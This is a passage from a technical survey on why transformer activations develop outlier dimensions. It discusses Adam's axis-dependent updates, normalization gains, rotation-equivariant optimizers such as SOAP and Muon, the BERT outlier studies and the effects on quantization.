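The second equation describes an ordinary transformer with the same stored weights, so in exact arithmetic $y$ would develop exactly as an ordinary stream does, outliers included. The only real difference is that the additions, with their rounding errors, happen in the rotated stream. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether rounding in the stream determines the outliers' directions, and the outliers aligned with the axes of the weights despite the rounding.

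The independent rotations change the model more, because no single change of basis can undo them. The first axis of one weight matrix now corresponds to a different direction in the stream from the first axis of the next. In this model the heavy tails almost disappeared, even in the basis each block reads, with only small ones left in the early layers. One layer seems to produce only a slight alignment with its axes, and large outliers build up when many layers share the same axes.

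Adam, which scales the update of each stored weight separately, was the strongest remaining axis-dependent step. Elhage and colleagues identified it as the cause only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination and could not rule out an unknown mechanism.

### How Adam can favour an axis

A single Adam step already depends on the axes, as the earlier example with the gradient (3, 4) showed. Over many steps, the dependence can steer growth towards an axis. Adam's update for each weight is

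$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

Suppose two weights receive the gradients (1, 11) and (1, −9) on alternate training batches. The average gradient is (1, 1), so plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves both weights equally far on average. Adam divides each average by the root mean square of that weight's gradients, which is 1 for the first weight and about 10 for the second. Ignoring sign and step size, Adam's average update is about (1, 0.1), which points almost along the first axis.

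If we turn the axes by 45 degrees so that the first one runs along the old diagonal, the gradients become (8.49, 7.07) and (−5.66, −7.07). Their average is (1.41, 0), so SGD takes the same step along the diagonal as before. The noise is now about equal on both axes, and Adam's average update is (0.20, 0), or (0.14, 0.14) in the old coordinates, which is also along the diagonal. Adam therefore turns towards the quieter axis only in the original basis. This is one way Adam could concentrate growth on single coordinates, though the training experiments don't establish that outliers arise this way.

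Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes Adam's dependence on the basis to squaring each coordinate of the gradient separately, which does not generally commute with rotations. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that signed permutations are the only exceptions for Adam, and Li and colleagues found the same for LoRA.

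Singh also measured the effect in a two-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 47. Singh trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order. Each pair started out computing the same function and differed only by a rotation of each head's queries and keys. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a pair separated only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training with Adam, their query-key products differed by 56%. Pairs trained with SGD drifted apart no more than rounding errors would explain. The experiment shows that the basis in which Adam operates affects what a transformer learns, but Singh rotated only queries and keys and didn't measure outliers in the residual stream.

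SGD is rotation-equivariant. If the initial weights come from a Gaussian, which has no preferred directions, and the normalization layers have no separate gains, then every rotated version of a model trained with SGD is exactly as likely as the original. Each activation vector in the stream therefore points in a random direction relative to the native axes, and its kurtosis should be about 3 however large the vector becomes.

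### Training without Adam

A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, is large enough to test the optimizer's effect. The excess kurtosis of its activations, which would be 0 for a Gaussian, passes 100 when the model is trained with Adam but stays near 0 throughout training with SGD and momentum. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss.

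The equal loss matters because otherwise the SGD model might lack outliers simply because it had learned less. The model's small size limits the result, though. It has few layers and an easy task, and large language models might have additional causes of outliers that are absent here. Repeating the comparison on a large model, with sixteen times as many steps, would also take a great deal of compute.

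Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran the comparison on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis, computed for each token and equal to 3 for a Gaussian, was about 140 with Adam and about 3.0 with SGD. It was 70 with RMSProp, which scales each weight's update using its squared gradients but doesn't average the gradients themselves. The models were not equally good, since SGD had the worst perplexity. The other comparison matched the loss, but this one used a model ten times as large, so each partly makes up for the other's weakness.

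Kaul and colleagues also replaced LayerNorm with a single-gain RMSNorm, and the outliers persisted, as they had for Elhage and colleagues. Removing the biases didn't eliminate them either.

OrthoAdam is an optimizer designed to avoid SGD's slowness. It multiplies the gradients by orthogonal matrices, applies Adam's averaging and scaling in that basis, and then rotates the update back. Combining it with a modified attention formula that allows a head to attend to nothing reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without hurting the model's performance. The attention formula alone had not removed the outliers, so the optimizer must have done so.

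OrthoAdam still gives each number its own step size and trains quickly. This result therefore shows that adaptive step sizes put outliers on the native axes only when the scaling takes place along those axes.

### Removing normalization

The experiments so far suggest that the normalization layer does not cause outliers, and He et al. at first found the same. They trained six-layer models of about 130 million parameters on computer code, using AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. They measured outliers with their own version of kurtosis, which runs from 1 to $d$. Outliers appeared with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without a gain, and kurtosis was highest without the gain. Post-norm models also had outliers.

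They then removed the normalization layers from the stream. Transformers usually train badly without these layers, so the replacement, called the Outlier Protected block, has to provide their benefits in other ways. It multiplies each block's contribution to the stream by roughly one over the square root of the depth. It also normalizes queries and keys inside the attention heads, which keeps attention from collapsing onto single tokens. It can also rescale the input to the MLP's activation function.

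The new block matched the pre-norm model's perplexity at three sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters, for example, both scored 13.9 on a collection of books. Kurtosis rose above 1,000 in one layer of the pre-norm model but only to about 20 in the Outlier Protected one. At 7 billion parameters, the pre-norm model averaged over 600 across its layers, while the other model never exceeded 10. (He and colleagues also describe some gaps as four orders of magnitude. A score that runs from 1 to $d$ can't differ by a factor of 10,000 unless the stream has at least 10,000 coordinates, so the peaks are easier to interpret.)

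The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of normalization. Shrinking the blocks' contributions also reduced outliers in a model that kept its LayerNorm, so this change may account for some of the improvement. The Outlier Protected block also has a normalization layer in its attention heads. Still, the difference after replacing the LayerNorm is so large that the layer very likely affects outliers.

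### Similar inputs make room for outliers

He and colleagues explain part of the difference with an identity that links kurtosis to how similar the tokens' activation vectors are. Let $X$ be a matrix with one token's vector in each of its $n$ rows, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. The entries of $X^{\top}X$ compare coordinates with one another, and the entries of $XX^{\top}$ compare tokens. The sum of squared entries is the same for both matrices, because

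$$\mathrm{tr}\big(X^{\top}X\,X^{\top}X\big)=\mathrm{tr}\big(XX^{\top}XX^{\top}\big)$$

The diagonal entries of $X^{\top}X$ are the coordinates' total squared sizes, and their squares add up to $n^2d$ times the kurtosis. If all token vectors have the same length, as they do after a gain-free RMSNorm, dividing by $n^2d$ gives

$$\text{kurtosis}+\frac1{n^2d}\sum_{i\ne j}\big(X^{\top}X\big)_{ij}^2\;=\;d\times\big(\text{average squared cosine between tokens}\big)$$

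The right side is large when the tokens' vectors all point in similar directions. The left side must then be large too, but this could come from the second term, which measures how strongly different coordinates vary together, rather than from high kurtosis. He and colleagues therefore describe the argument as not fully rigorous.

A rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so it doesn't change the right side. It can only change how the total is split between the two terms on the left. Suppose there are 768 coordinates and every token has the same vector, so that the total is 768. If the vector lies along one axis, the kurtosis is 768 and the second term is 0. If all its entries are 1 or −1, the kurtosis is 1 and the second term is 767.

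The same holds when the tokens are merely similar. Suppose any two have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share one large component and otherwise differ at random. The kurtosis is about 490 if the shared component lies along a native axis, but only about 2.3 if it points in a random direction.

In the pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000 also had the most similar tokens. The average similarity between tokens in that layer peaked above 0.8, at about the same point in training as the kurtosis. He and colleagues add that this link between similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately. We would expect this if the similarity sets the total and the optimizer affects how it is divided.

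### Changing the normalization and the optimizer together

Besides changing the architecture, He and colleagues tried the SOAP optimizer. For each weight matrix, SOAP tracks the main directions along which the gradients vary, rotates the gradient so that these directions become the axes, runs Adam in those axes and rotates the resulting update back. If we rotate the weights, these directions rotate with them, so the native axes no longer have a special role in the optimizer. SOAP greatly reduced the outliers, even with the gain-free RMSNorm, which had produced the highest kurtosis under AdamW. AdaFactor, another optimizer that scales updates using squared gradients, also produced fewer outliers when it ran in rotated axes.

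In the clearest comparison, He et al. trained models with the 125-million-parameter OPT design on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. They varied the transformer block and the optimizer, then quantized the weights and activations to 8 bits. The table gives kurtosis averaged over the layers.

| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm with LayerNorm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
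| Pre-norm with LayerNorm | AdamW, larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Pre-norm with LayerNorm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW, larger $\epsilon$ | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The SOAP runs used the smaller $\epsilon$, so the matching AdamW figures are a kurtosis of 61.4 and an 8-bit perplexity of 59.0. The drop from AdamW to SOAP is still large. The row above SOAP lists a kurtosis of 43.6 and a perplexity of 216.2, but those runs used the larger $\epsilon$, and the perplexity is noisy, with a standard deviation of 87.5 over three quantization runs.

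The optimizer adds the constant $\epsilon$ to $\sqrt v$ for every weight, so a larger value makes the step sizes vary less between weights. Raising $\epsilon$ lowered the kurtosis for both blocks. In the 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model, raising it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ kept the peak below 10 but slowed training considerably. A lower learning rate also reduced outliers, in some cases without slowing training.

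Elhage and colleagues found that outliers persist when the normalization layer treats all axes alike, while He and colleagues found that most outliers disappear when the layer is removed. These findings are compatible if normalization and the optimizer have different effects. A normalization layer that prefers no axis could still promote a large component shared by many tokens, and Adam could then align this component with a few native axes. This is an inference, although He and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between pre-norm layers and per-weight scaling.

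The table fits this account. Changing only the optimizer reduces the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1, and changing only the block reduces it to 12.0. Changing both reduces it to 1.2, which is within the range for random axes (at most about 3 on this scale). Since 5.1 is slightly above that range, the pre-norm model must have kept some axis dependence after the optimizer changed. LayerNorm's separate gains are a plausible cause.

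If the optimizer only determines the direction of the large component, a pre-norm model trained with SOAP or SGD should still have that component, pointing between the axes. This prediction is still open. Kurtosis on the native axes can't detect such a component, but the average cosine between tokens and the share of the activations' squared length in their strongest direction could, because neither changes under rotation. If these measures were also much smaller under SOAP, the optimizer would be influencing the component's size as well as its direction.

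### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

The largest test of these ideas comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters and removed the sources of axis dependence in several combinations. In place of Adam they used Muon, an optimizer that works on a whole weight matrix at once. If the smoothed gradient has the singular value decomposition $G=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, Muon updates the weights by

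$$-\eta\,UV^{\top}$$

Muon's update keeps the directions in $G$ but gives them all the same strength. If we rotate $G$, the update rotates in the same way, so Muon has no preferred axes on either side of the matrix.

Park and colleagues normally trained the embeddings with Adam, because the large vocabulary makes the embedding matrix very large and therefore awkward for Muon. To keep the axes privileged by Adam out of the residual stream, they added a learned square matrix after the embedding and another before the output head. Both are initialized as orthogonal matrices and can be merged into the adjacent embedding and output matrices after training. The researchers also replaced RMSNorm's per-dimension gains with a single shared gain. The table shows excess kurtosis after 100 billion training tokens.

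| Main weight matrices | Embeddings | Gains | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | Separate | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | Separate | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Adam, with extra matrices | Separate | 703.23 |
| Muon | Muon | Separate | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam, with extra matrices | Single | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam with Muon in the main matrices barely reduced the excess kurtosis. Switching to a single gain then lowered it from 1,575 to 67, and adding the extra matrices brought it to almost exactly zero, the Gaussian value, which neither of these two changes achieved alone.

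Elhage and colleagues may have seen no benefit from removing the gains because their model used Adam throughout. If either Adam or separate gains can align outliers with the axes, removing the gains would make no visible difference while Adam still updates every matrix. The gains would become important once most of the model is trained without Adam. Park and colleagues didn't test this directly at their scale by training a version with Adam and a single gain, but smaller experiments by Elhage and colleagues and by Kaul and colleagues combined the two and found outliers.

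A normalization layer may therefore encourage large shared components regardless of its formula, and a layer with separate gains can also help determine the axes. This is consistent with the folding argument, which concerns the function a trained pre-norm model computes, not how the gains affect training.

The last row shows that normalization alone does not put outliers on native axes. The model's normalization layers have a single gain, so they act the same way in all directions, as do the updates to the main weight matrices. Its activations looked Gaussian on the native axes, as predicted for rotation-equivariant training. Park and colleagues also found none of the massive activations that appeared in the Adam model, although attention sinks persisted.

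They then trained the model with all three changes on a trillion tokens, and the kurtosis stayed low throughout. After quantization to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed. They tested only one model size and no other optimizer that works on whole matrices.

### A conflicting comparison of six optimizers

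Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compared more optimizers in *Beyond Outliers* and found mixed results. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one. Higher learning rates increased this ratio for every optimizer, which agrees with He and colleagues. Muon had the lowest ratio, but Shampoo, a relative of SOAP that also adapts to whole matrices, had the highest, above AdamW.

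Shampoo is rotation-equivariant in its standard form, so on the simplest account it should not favour the native axes. However, Vlassis and colleagues used the OLMo 2 design, whose output gains privilege those axes under any optimizer. This could explain why outliers occur under Shampoo, but not why they are larger than under AdamW.

Vlassis et al. report the ratio for the input to the output head, at the end of the network. A ranking of optimizers based on it may not hold for earlier layers, where the pre-norm model's outliers were largest. He et al. found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the final layers, and that kurtosis there is similar with and without normalization in the blocks.

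The same study's results are a reason not to use quantization accuracy as a measure of outlier size. Vlassis and colleagues trained each model to the same loss and then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 63.88% with Shampoo, 62.51% with AdamW and 47.75% with Muon, even though Muon had the smallest outliers. Most of the error in a layer came from earlier layers and was amplified as it passed through the network. He and colleagues found that kurtosis tracked the loss from 8-bit rounding, but that relation evidently doesn't hold for every optimizer and precision.

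### Optimizers that rotate the gradient

Gong and colleagues describe SOAP, Muon and a related optimizer, SPlus, as versions of one procedure. In simplified form, each updates a weight matrix by

$$\Delta W\;\propto\;-R\,f\big(R^{\top}G\big)$$

SOAP, SPlus and Muon each rotate the gradient $G$ into new axes, rescale it there with a function $f$, and rotate the result back. All three use the eigenvectors of $GG^{\top}$ as the rotation $R$. For $f$, SOAP applies Adam, SPlus keeps only the signs of the entries, and Muon scales each row to the same length.

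Gong and colleagues' own optimizer, ARO (Adaptively Rotated Optimization), chooses $R$ to suit the function $f$ instead of always using the eigenvectors. In models with up to 8 billion active parameters, AdamW needed 1.3 to 1.35 times as much training as ARO to reach the same loss, and Muon needed 1.1 to 1.15 times as much. They also apply ARO to the embeddings and the output head, which Muon recipes usually train with Adam.

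If the inference from Park and colleagues' results is right, that wider coverage should help reduce outliers. But the rotation in this formula acts on only one side of each matrix, so the function $f$ can still favour the native coordinates on the other side. When that other side belongs to the residual stream, rotating the gradient may not remove the stream's special axes. Separate gains would also remain a source of special axes. ARO's faster training doesn't show whether these axes are removed, because Elhage and colleagues' rotated models had fewer outliers but didn't learn any faster.

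Muon is now used in large-scale training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a version of Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Developers who use Muon usually keep Adam for some of the parameters. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), for example, uses Muon for the attention and MLP weights of a Portuguese language model and AdamW for the embeddings and normalization layers. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with a similar combination still had an excess kurtosis of 1,575, so we can't assume that a model has no outlier dimensions just because its developers used Muon.

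Switching to Muon after pre-training seems to have little effect on activation outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon on eight tasks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two and nearly the same on the other two. This is unsurprising, because a rotation-equivariant optimizer like Muon has no tendency to rotate existing outliers away from the native axes, even though it doesn't tend to create new ones there.

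## Outlier dimensions observed in trained language models

Researchers noticed outlier dimensions in published models before anyone trained models specifically to study them. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups found a few unusually large coordinates in BERT, GPT-2 and similar models. The groups linked these outliers to LayerNorm's parameters, word position, token frequency or model size, but later work has weakened or narrowed most of these explanations. According to a 2026 account, the outliers control how much a normalization layer shrinks the other coordinates.

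### Disabling two coordinates in BERT

BERT is a post-norm model that learns by filling in masked words. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) examined the gains and biases of the LayerNorm at the end of each BERT layer. They looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base, which has 768 coordinates and 12 layers, has two, 308 and 381. They then set the gain and bias of both to zero in every layer, which changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

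Disabling two outlier dimensions in BERT raised its loss on Wikipedia text from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling random pairs of other dimensions raised it to only 2.31 on average. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, disabling two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

This damage came from removing the same dimensions in layer after layer, and the size of the parameters alone doesn't explain it. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed BERT's 24 largest gains and the matching biases, also 48 parameters, the loss rose only to 2.74. Disabling the two outlier dimensions in just the last layer also did little harm.

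BERT can also learn to work without the two outlier coordinates. When the researchers disabled both after fine-tuning BERT on a task, scores fell by up to 44 points, but when they disabled both before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 3 points.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. When they disabled both coordinates, BERT's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. However, their definition of outlier dimensions included only coordinates that did unusually large damage when disabled.

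In a separately trained BERT, the outlier dimensions were 218 and 674, so which dimensions become outliers seems to depend on the random starting weights.

### Position, frequency and punctuation

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, started from activations instead of parameters. Coordinate 588 held the largest value in every one of the 3.59 million token vectors they collected from RoBERTa-base. They also found extreme values at that coordinate in the model's position embeddings, which are learned vectors that mark each token's place in the text.

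To test whether outliers depend on position embeddings, Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without them. The model without position embeddings had no outliers, but its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version, because it could not tell word order. The outliers might have been missing because the model had learned so little. Learned position embeddings are also not necessary for outliers, since Llama-2 has large outliers but uses rotary position embedding.

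Puccetti and colleagues proposed token frequency as an explanation for outlier dimensions. In BERT, a token's frequency in the training text correlated much more strongly with the size of its values in these dimensions than in random ones. When they disabled the outlier dimensions, the model predicted common words too often and rare words not often enough.

Frequency explains coordinate 381 better than coordinate 308. Disabling coordinate 381 did the most damage in layers 4 to 6, where its correlation with frequency was also highest. Coordinate 308 correlated most strongly with frequency in the early layers, but disabling it did the most damage near the final layer.

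Other kinds of transformer give mixed evidence. An image model had two outlier dimensions, although image patches have no vocabulary with common and rare words. Disabling these dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at classifying images into 100 classes from 92.5% to 84.9%. A protein model and a speech model had no outlier dimensions, and Puccetti and colleagues suggest the reason is that their vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens.

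Position and frequency are also hard to separate in ordinary text. BERT's first token is always the same start marker, so that marker is also extremely common. The frequency correlation persisted after the researchers excluded such markers, but punctuation raises the same problem. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that outlier dimensions in four models responded especially to full stops, the first position, or both.

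### Similarity scores that depend on one coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel were mainly interested in cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two tokens' vectors are. It is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose two vectors both have 10 as their first entry and 99 other entries that are randomly 1 or −1. The first entry contributes $100/199$, or about 0.5, to their cosine similarity, and the rest contribute about zero on average. Two unrelated tokens then look fairly similar because of one shared value.

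In two late layers of XLNet, another 768-coordinate model, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, that coordinate's mean value was 180, while the other coordinates averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. In BERT's eleventh layer, similarities computed without one coordinate explained less than 5% of the variance in the original similarities.

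Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates to zero in one late layer at a time. Doing this in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two coordinates in every layer of XLNet, which raised its loss from 5.2 to 8.4. Both results can hold because a coordinate can matter throughout the network and still have little direct effect on the final prediction.

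### Model size or training recipe

Outliers became an engineering problem when 8-bit rounding started to fail on large models. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers et al. (2022) studied models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its magnitude reached at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions.

As models grew from 6 billion to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions with outliers rose from 35% to 75%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions (at most seven) to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

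The remedy was to keep these few coordinates at 16 bits and round the rest to 8. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the simplest 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while the mixed method left it at 12.45.

The jump is less sudden than it first appears, because the increase in affected layers was smooth when Dettmers and colleagues plotted it against perplexity instead of parameter count. The number of outlier dimensions also depends on the threshold used to define them. Dettmers and colleagues set theirs so that their smallest model would have exactly one, while Elhage and colleagues used a looser criterion and counted dozens per layer in a model not much larger.

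Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, showed that size alone does not determine how much performance a model loses when it is rounded to 8 bits. They trained models with the same architecture but different training settings. One setting was weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. At 6 billion parameters, rounding reduced performance by 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001, but by only 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1. Limiting the size of gradients, avoiding dropout and using a 16-bit number format with a wider range also made the drop smaller. With the best settings, a model with 52 billion parameters lost only about a quarter of a percent.

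These percentages measure the damage from rounding, which doesn't always correspond to the size of the outliers. But Ahmadian and colleagues also analysed the activations and concluded that outlier dimensions depend on training conditions rather than scale. All their models used AdamW, so knowing which optimizer was used isn't enough to predict how severe a model's outliers will be.

### How gains amplify outliers

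BERT's outlier dimensions have unusually large LayerNorm gains, which makes LayerNorm a likely cause of the outliers. *Outlier Suppression* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2022) describes the gain as an amplifier. At coordinate 308, both the gain and LayerNorm's output were extreme, and removing the gain from the output made the outliers milder.

Before the gain acts, a normalized vector with 768 coordinates has length $\sqrt{768}$, so no entry can exceed about 27.7 in magnitude. Wei and colleagues report outputs as low as about −60 in a BERT with biases of at most about 3, so the gain must at least double some values.

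They used this to improve rounding. Across twelve LayerNorms, the cosine similarity between the exact output and its 6-bit version was 93.3% to 98.6% with the gain and 98.7% to 99.4% without it. To keep the model's function the same, they folded the gain into the next weight matrix. Because BERT is post-norm, they also had to multiply by the gain separately on the skip connection.

Gains can amplify outliers, but outliers can also occur without them. Weaker outliers remained in BERT after the gain was removed, and models trained without separate gains in the experiments described earlier also developed outliers.

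In pre-norm models, the gain can't directly enlarge a coordinate of the residual stream. Recent pre-norm models have very small gains on their outlier dimensions, the opposite of BERT. A likely reason is that post-norm resets the length of the stream after every addition, so a large gain helps restore the outlier each time. In a pre-norm model, an outlier stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

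This difference complicates comparisons between the two designs. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the MLP output weights for one coordinate in GPT-2, which is pre-norm, the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. They attribute the small effect to GPT-2's larger size. Their intervention was also weaker, because the embedding and the attention blocks could still write to that coordinate. Disabling six coordinates at once, however, increased perplexity more than 300-fold.

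### A large coordinate as a volume control

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, offer a reason why large outliers come with small gains. They use the term "residual sinks" for outlier dimensions that stay large on most tokens, whatever the text, and found them in the recent pre-norm models Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. Residual sinks are distinct from massive activations, which GPT-OSS lacks. The gains on residual sinks can be as low as 0.006, while most other gains are near 1.

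RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the vector's root mean square, which can depend mostly on one large coordinate. The earlier vector, with one entry of size 10 and 99 of size 1, has a root mean square of 1.41, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.71. If the large entry grows to 30, they shrink to 0.32. A gain of 0.006 on the outlier's coordinate then reduces the outlier to less than 0.06. The block therefore receives smaller ordinary coordinates and almost none of the outlier.

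Qiu and colleagues prove a general bound. Let coordinate $k$ be the outlier and let $r=|x_k|/\lVert x\rVert$ be its size relative to the length of the whole vector. RMSNorm's output is $y_i=\sqrt d\,\gamma_i x_i/\lVert x\rVert$, so

$$\mathrm{RMS}(y)^2=\sum_i\gamma_i^2\,\frac{x_i^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}=\gamma_k^2r^2+\sum_{i\ne k}\gamma_i^2\,\frac{x_i^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

The other coordinates hold a share $1-r^2$ of the squared length. If no gain is larger in size than $\gamma_{\max}$, and the outlier's gain is at most $\epsilon\gamma_{\max}$, then

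$$\mathrm{RMS}(y)\le\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

For an outlier with $r=0.9$ and a tiny gain, the bound is about $\sqrt{0.19}\,\gamma_{\max}$, or $0.44\,\gamma_{\max}$. With $r=0.99$ it falls to $0.14\,\gamma_{\max}$. This reduction depends on the small gain, because with $\epsilon=1$ the bound stays at $\gamma_{\max}$ however large the outlier becomes.

A large constant outlier also partly cancels the effect of normalization on the other coordinates. RMSNorm normally removes the overall scale of its input. But if the outlier is always 100, the 99 other entries come out at 0.10 when they have size 1 and at 0.20 when they have size 2, so the output still reflects their original size.

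A large component would shrink the rest equally in any direction, but the network can suppress it more easily when it lies on a native axis. One small gain is enough there, whereas in any other direction every matrix applied to the vector has to filter it out. This advantage depends on each coordinate having its own gain, which may partly explain why Park and colleagues saw such a large drop in kurtosis when they gave all coordinates a single gain. Adam's bias toward the native axes could add to the effect.

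### Removing or replacing the device

Qiu and colleagues tested their account by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. The table shows models with gated attention, which reduces attention sinks and massive activations and so leaves mainly the outlier dimensions.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
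| Activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 32 | 2.041 |
| Learned multipliers before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Learned gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

With DynamicTanh, no coordinate can scale down the others. The outliers nearly disappeared, but the loss rose by 0.084. Adding a gate after DynamicTanh reduced the loss to 1.969, reversing most of that increase.

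Clipping hurt much less than we might expect if outliers were essential. However, clipping doesn't fully disable the device, because only the outlier's relative size matters. If one of these models' 2,048 coordinates is 10 and the others are 0.05, the large one still has $r=0.98$. The losses also differ by only a few thousandths, and some of these differences could be due to chance, since only one loss is reported per setting.

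The learned multipliers scale each coordinate before RMSNorm, so a coordinate can dominate the root mean square without being large in the residual stream. After training, one multiplier had reached 7.19, while the gain for the same coordinate was only 0.06. The network had apparently learned parameters that reproduce the effect of an outlier dimension, with the large multiplier increasing the root mean square and the small gain suppressing the coordinate's own output.

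The gate does the rescaling explicitly, multiplying each normalized coordinate by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The most extreme gain was 0.73 in a model with the gate and 0.004 in a model without it. In a larger model, with 24.6 billion parameters, the gate raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8.

That improvement may have come from the flexibility of having a gate for every coordinate, so it doesn't show that the outliers had been rescaling. A version with a single gate value per token is a better test, since an outlier can provide only one scaling value per token. This version reduced the outliers about as much but performed close to the baseline. This is what we'd expect if the single gate replaced the outliers' rescaling and the extra performance of the per-coordinate gates came from their flexibility.

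He and colleagues trained working models with few or no outliers, and so did Park and colleagues, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that outlier-driven rescaling is "essential" to training is too strong. However, the model trained by Park and colleagues could still have a large component along a direction that isn't aligned with any single native axis, and this component could provide the same rescaling.

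### The direction that LayerNorm deletes

Gupta and colleagues found that hidden vectors have, on average, almost no component along the all-ones direction, the component that LayerNorm removes. In six of their seven models, the average angle between the vectors and this direction was within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. The average was 90.01 degrees in Llama-3 8B, even though its RMSNorm layers keep this component and would let blocks read it.

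The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the angle with the all-ones vector was about 101.5 degrees. Its deviation from 90 degrees is roughly eight times what is typical for random vectors with 1,600 coordinates, so it is unlikely to be chance. Even so, the all-ones component accounts for only about 4% of a vector's squared length.

An angle near 90 degrees to the all-ones direction shows that models make little use of that direction, the only one LayerNorm treats specially. It is weak evidence about anything else, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The native axes are also nearly perpendicular to the all-ones direction, so measuring this angle would not reveal even the most extreme outlier dimension.

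### Content or hidden parameter

An outlier dimension could carry information about the text, or it could act as a hidden parameter, a nearly constant number that sets how the network runs. There is evidence for both. Frequency, position and punctuation are information about a token, though rather basic. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) found that after fine-tuning, a single outlier dimension could be enough to perform a task with few errors. Such a dimension can therefore carry useful information, but fine-tuning may have put it there.

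The residual sinks that Qiu and colleagues describe look more like hidden parameters, because they stay large regardless of the input, and the gains then suppress them. The disagreement may partly reflect different definitions, since an outlier dimension can be a coordinate with a large average and little variation in one study and a coordinate that varies widely around zero in another.

Deleting an outlier coordinate doesn't establish whether it carries information either. Setting an outlier with $r=0.9$ to zero before RMSNorm makes all the other coordinates come out 2.3 times larger, and the model may fail because of this rescaling even if the outlier carried no information. Deleting an ordinary coordinate has no such side effect, so the usual comparison with random coordinates can't separate the effect of lost information from the effect of rescaling.

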